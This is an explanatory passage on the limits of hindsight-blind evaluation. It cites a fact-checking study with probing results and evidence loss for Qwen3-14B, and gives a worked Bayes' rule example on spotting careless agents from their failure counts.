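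Removing knowledge from inside a model is harder still. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a small classifier that judged claims using a larger model's internal features and was penalised for using information about later events. However strong the penalty was, a probe could still predict a little of that information from the features the classifier relied on (an R² of about 0.03, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

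The same study shows how much legitimate evidence blinding can remove. Articles written after a claim often reveal whether it was true, so the researchers also had a model, Qwen3-14B, judge claims using only evidence from before the claim. In one dataset, this left 54% of the true-or-false claims with no evidence. The model did worse without the later articles, but the researchers attribute part of the drop to missing evidence rather than the loss of hindsight.

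Blind reviews of single decisions can also miss a pattern. Return to the agents in the earlier example, of which 70% are careful and fail 5% of the time, while 30% are careless and fail 20% of the time. Suppose one agent has failed in 4 of 20 independent runs, and the records are too thin to show any carelessness. A blind judge might pass all 20 decisions. But Bayes' rule puts the chance that this agent is careful at only about 12%:

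P(careful | 4 failures in 20) = (0.70 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95¹⁶) / (0.70 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95¹⁶ + 0.30 × 0.20⁴ × 0.80¹⁶) ≈ 0.12

A developer choosing between agents should therefore count their results as well as collecting blind ratings. An agent that has good ratings but fails too often needs closer examination, because the records may be incomplete.
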